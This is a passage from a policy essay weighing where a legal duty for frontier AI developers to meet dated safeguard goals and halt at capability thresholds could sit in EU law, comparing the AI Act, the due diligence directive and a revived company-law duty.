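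A halt binds only the developers that the law covers. The chairs wrote the EU Code's safety chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it, according to a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The small number makes supervision easier, and today those companies probably include most of the developers that could cross a threshold first, though that may change.

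The chairs explain that the AI Act's idea of systemic risk centres on models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. But a dangerous ability stays dangerous after better models appear. If a leading model can help a novice make a weapon in 2027, and a small company builds an equally capable one in 2029, the second model is just as dangerous, even though it may be far behind the frontier by then. California's and New York's revenue tests have a similar gap, since a company can build a powerful model before it earns $500 million a year. However, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires a state department to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions that decide who is covered.

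A better test of coverage would include any developer, whatever its size, whose model might cross a listed threshold. Developers abroad would still be partly out of reach, because the EU can keep a foreign model off its market but can't stop a company from training it elsewhere or publishing the weights. The specimen duty could let the regulator relax a halt if an uncovered rival had already released an equally dangerous model. OpenAI's framework contains a similar clause, but under the duty the decision would rest with a regulator, which would not profit from it.

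The objection about expertise is strongest if the duty belongs to general company law. An official who checks whether companies have adopted climate plans can read an emissions table, but may be unable to judge whether a biology test was any good. Specialist regulators are short of people too. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its powers took effect. With 5 to 15 companies to cover, that is about two to seven people per company. METR's team needed 11 weeks to examine one question at one company.

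New York has given its Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules under the state's act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A financial regulator should know how to supervise companies that would prefer to judge themselves, but it will have to hire or borrow people who can evaluate models. Whichever body holds the legal power, specialists will probably have to make the technical judgements. A company-law regulator could check deadlines and board procedures, and refer questions about capability to an AI agency.

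Finally, two laws might be simpler. This is a good argument if it means one law for climate and another for AI. Emissions and model capabilities need different measurements and different experts, and lawmakers covering both in one set of requirements would probably end up with vague terms like "appropriate" and "best efforts". At most, a common duty could set shared procedures (adopt a plan, review it, let outsiders check it), with a separate schedule for each risk.

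The dates and triggers in AI commitments are better kept in one law, because they affect each other. The deadlines for safeguards depend on when models are forecast to reach the capability threshold, and starting work on the safeguards earlier shortens any halt that the threshold triggers. If one law set the dates and another set the halt, two regulators would need the same evidence, and each might wait for the other to act. A developer could also tell the first regulator that its models were far from the threshold and the second that its safeguards were nearly ready.

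### Where could it sit in EU law?

With the climate plan duty gone, there are three plausible places for a combined duty in EU law.

One option is to revive a company-law duty like the deleted Article 22. This would be the only route to a single plan duty for both climate and AI. It would reach the board, which approves budgets and can delay a product. It would also apply to the whole company instead of to each model it sells, which matters for AI because a developer may use its most capable model internally for months before any customer sees it. The old article also has useful wording on time-bound targets, yearly updates and the role of a company's governing bodies.

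This would be politically difficult, however. EU legislators have only just removed the duty as too burdensome, and adding AI would increase the burden. ClientEarth point out that the Commission must review by 26 July 2031 which companies the due diligence directive covers. The review would be an opportunity to reopen the subject, but it is more than four years away.

The second possibility is to use the surviving due diligence duties, which will still require large companies to identify and prevent harm to human rights and the environment. ClientEarth argues that these duties still cover climate change, because the directive's annex lists "harmful emissions" separately from air and water pollution. By similar reasoning, a developer whose model could help someone kill thousands of people might have to treat that as a threat to the right to life. This route needs no new directive, and because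 the duty is general, it could cover dangers that nobody had thought to put on a list of thresholds.

But the directive is an awkward fit for AI. It concerns a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its business partners, which do not include a stranger who tricks a model into helping with a weapon. Companies will not have to comply until July 2029, more than two years after the date when Anthropic thinks its systems might be able to automate the work of top research teams. The duty will apply only to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to foreign ones with more than €1.5 billion in EU turnover, so a small laboratory with a very dangerous model would be exempt.

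Reviews are also too infrequent. The Omnibus reform requires companies to assess the effectiveness of their due diligence every five years instead of every year. A developer that released a new model every two months would release 30 between scheduled reviews. Companies must reassess sooner if circumstances change significantly, but the company would be the first to judge whether they had.

Climate litigation shows another limit of a general duty. Çalık describes how the Hague Court of Appeal found in 2024 that Shell had a duty of care to reduce its emissions, but did not uphold the order to cut them by 45%. A court may be willing to require a company to act but reluctant to decide by how much. For AI, it would have to choose a threshold, a safeguard and a date, with less science to rely on. Lawmakers who want a deadline will probably have to write it themselves or give a regulator the power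 to set it.

The AI Act is the third and most practical possibility. Its regulator already covers the right companies and can restrict access to the market. The Code supplies thresholds, a halt condition, forecasts and regular reviews. The Commission could try a dated version fairly quickly by asking signatories to add safeguard goals to the frameworks they already write and to link those goals to their forecasts. The link would also define "soon". If the forecast gave a 10% chance of crossing a threshold within the time needed to build a safeguard, the developer would have to start building it.

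Because the Code is optional, a duty on every covered developer would require an amendment to the Act itself. It would also require money for inspectors. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers warn that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify companies' reported computing power and test results. Otherwise, a developer could report that a safeguard was working by its deadline, and the regulator would have to rely on that report.

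The AI Act would not bring back climate plans, and it gives boards a smaller role than a company-law duty would. These are reasons to restore a climate duty separately, if legislators ever want one, but they do not justify delaying AI deadlines until that happens.
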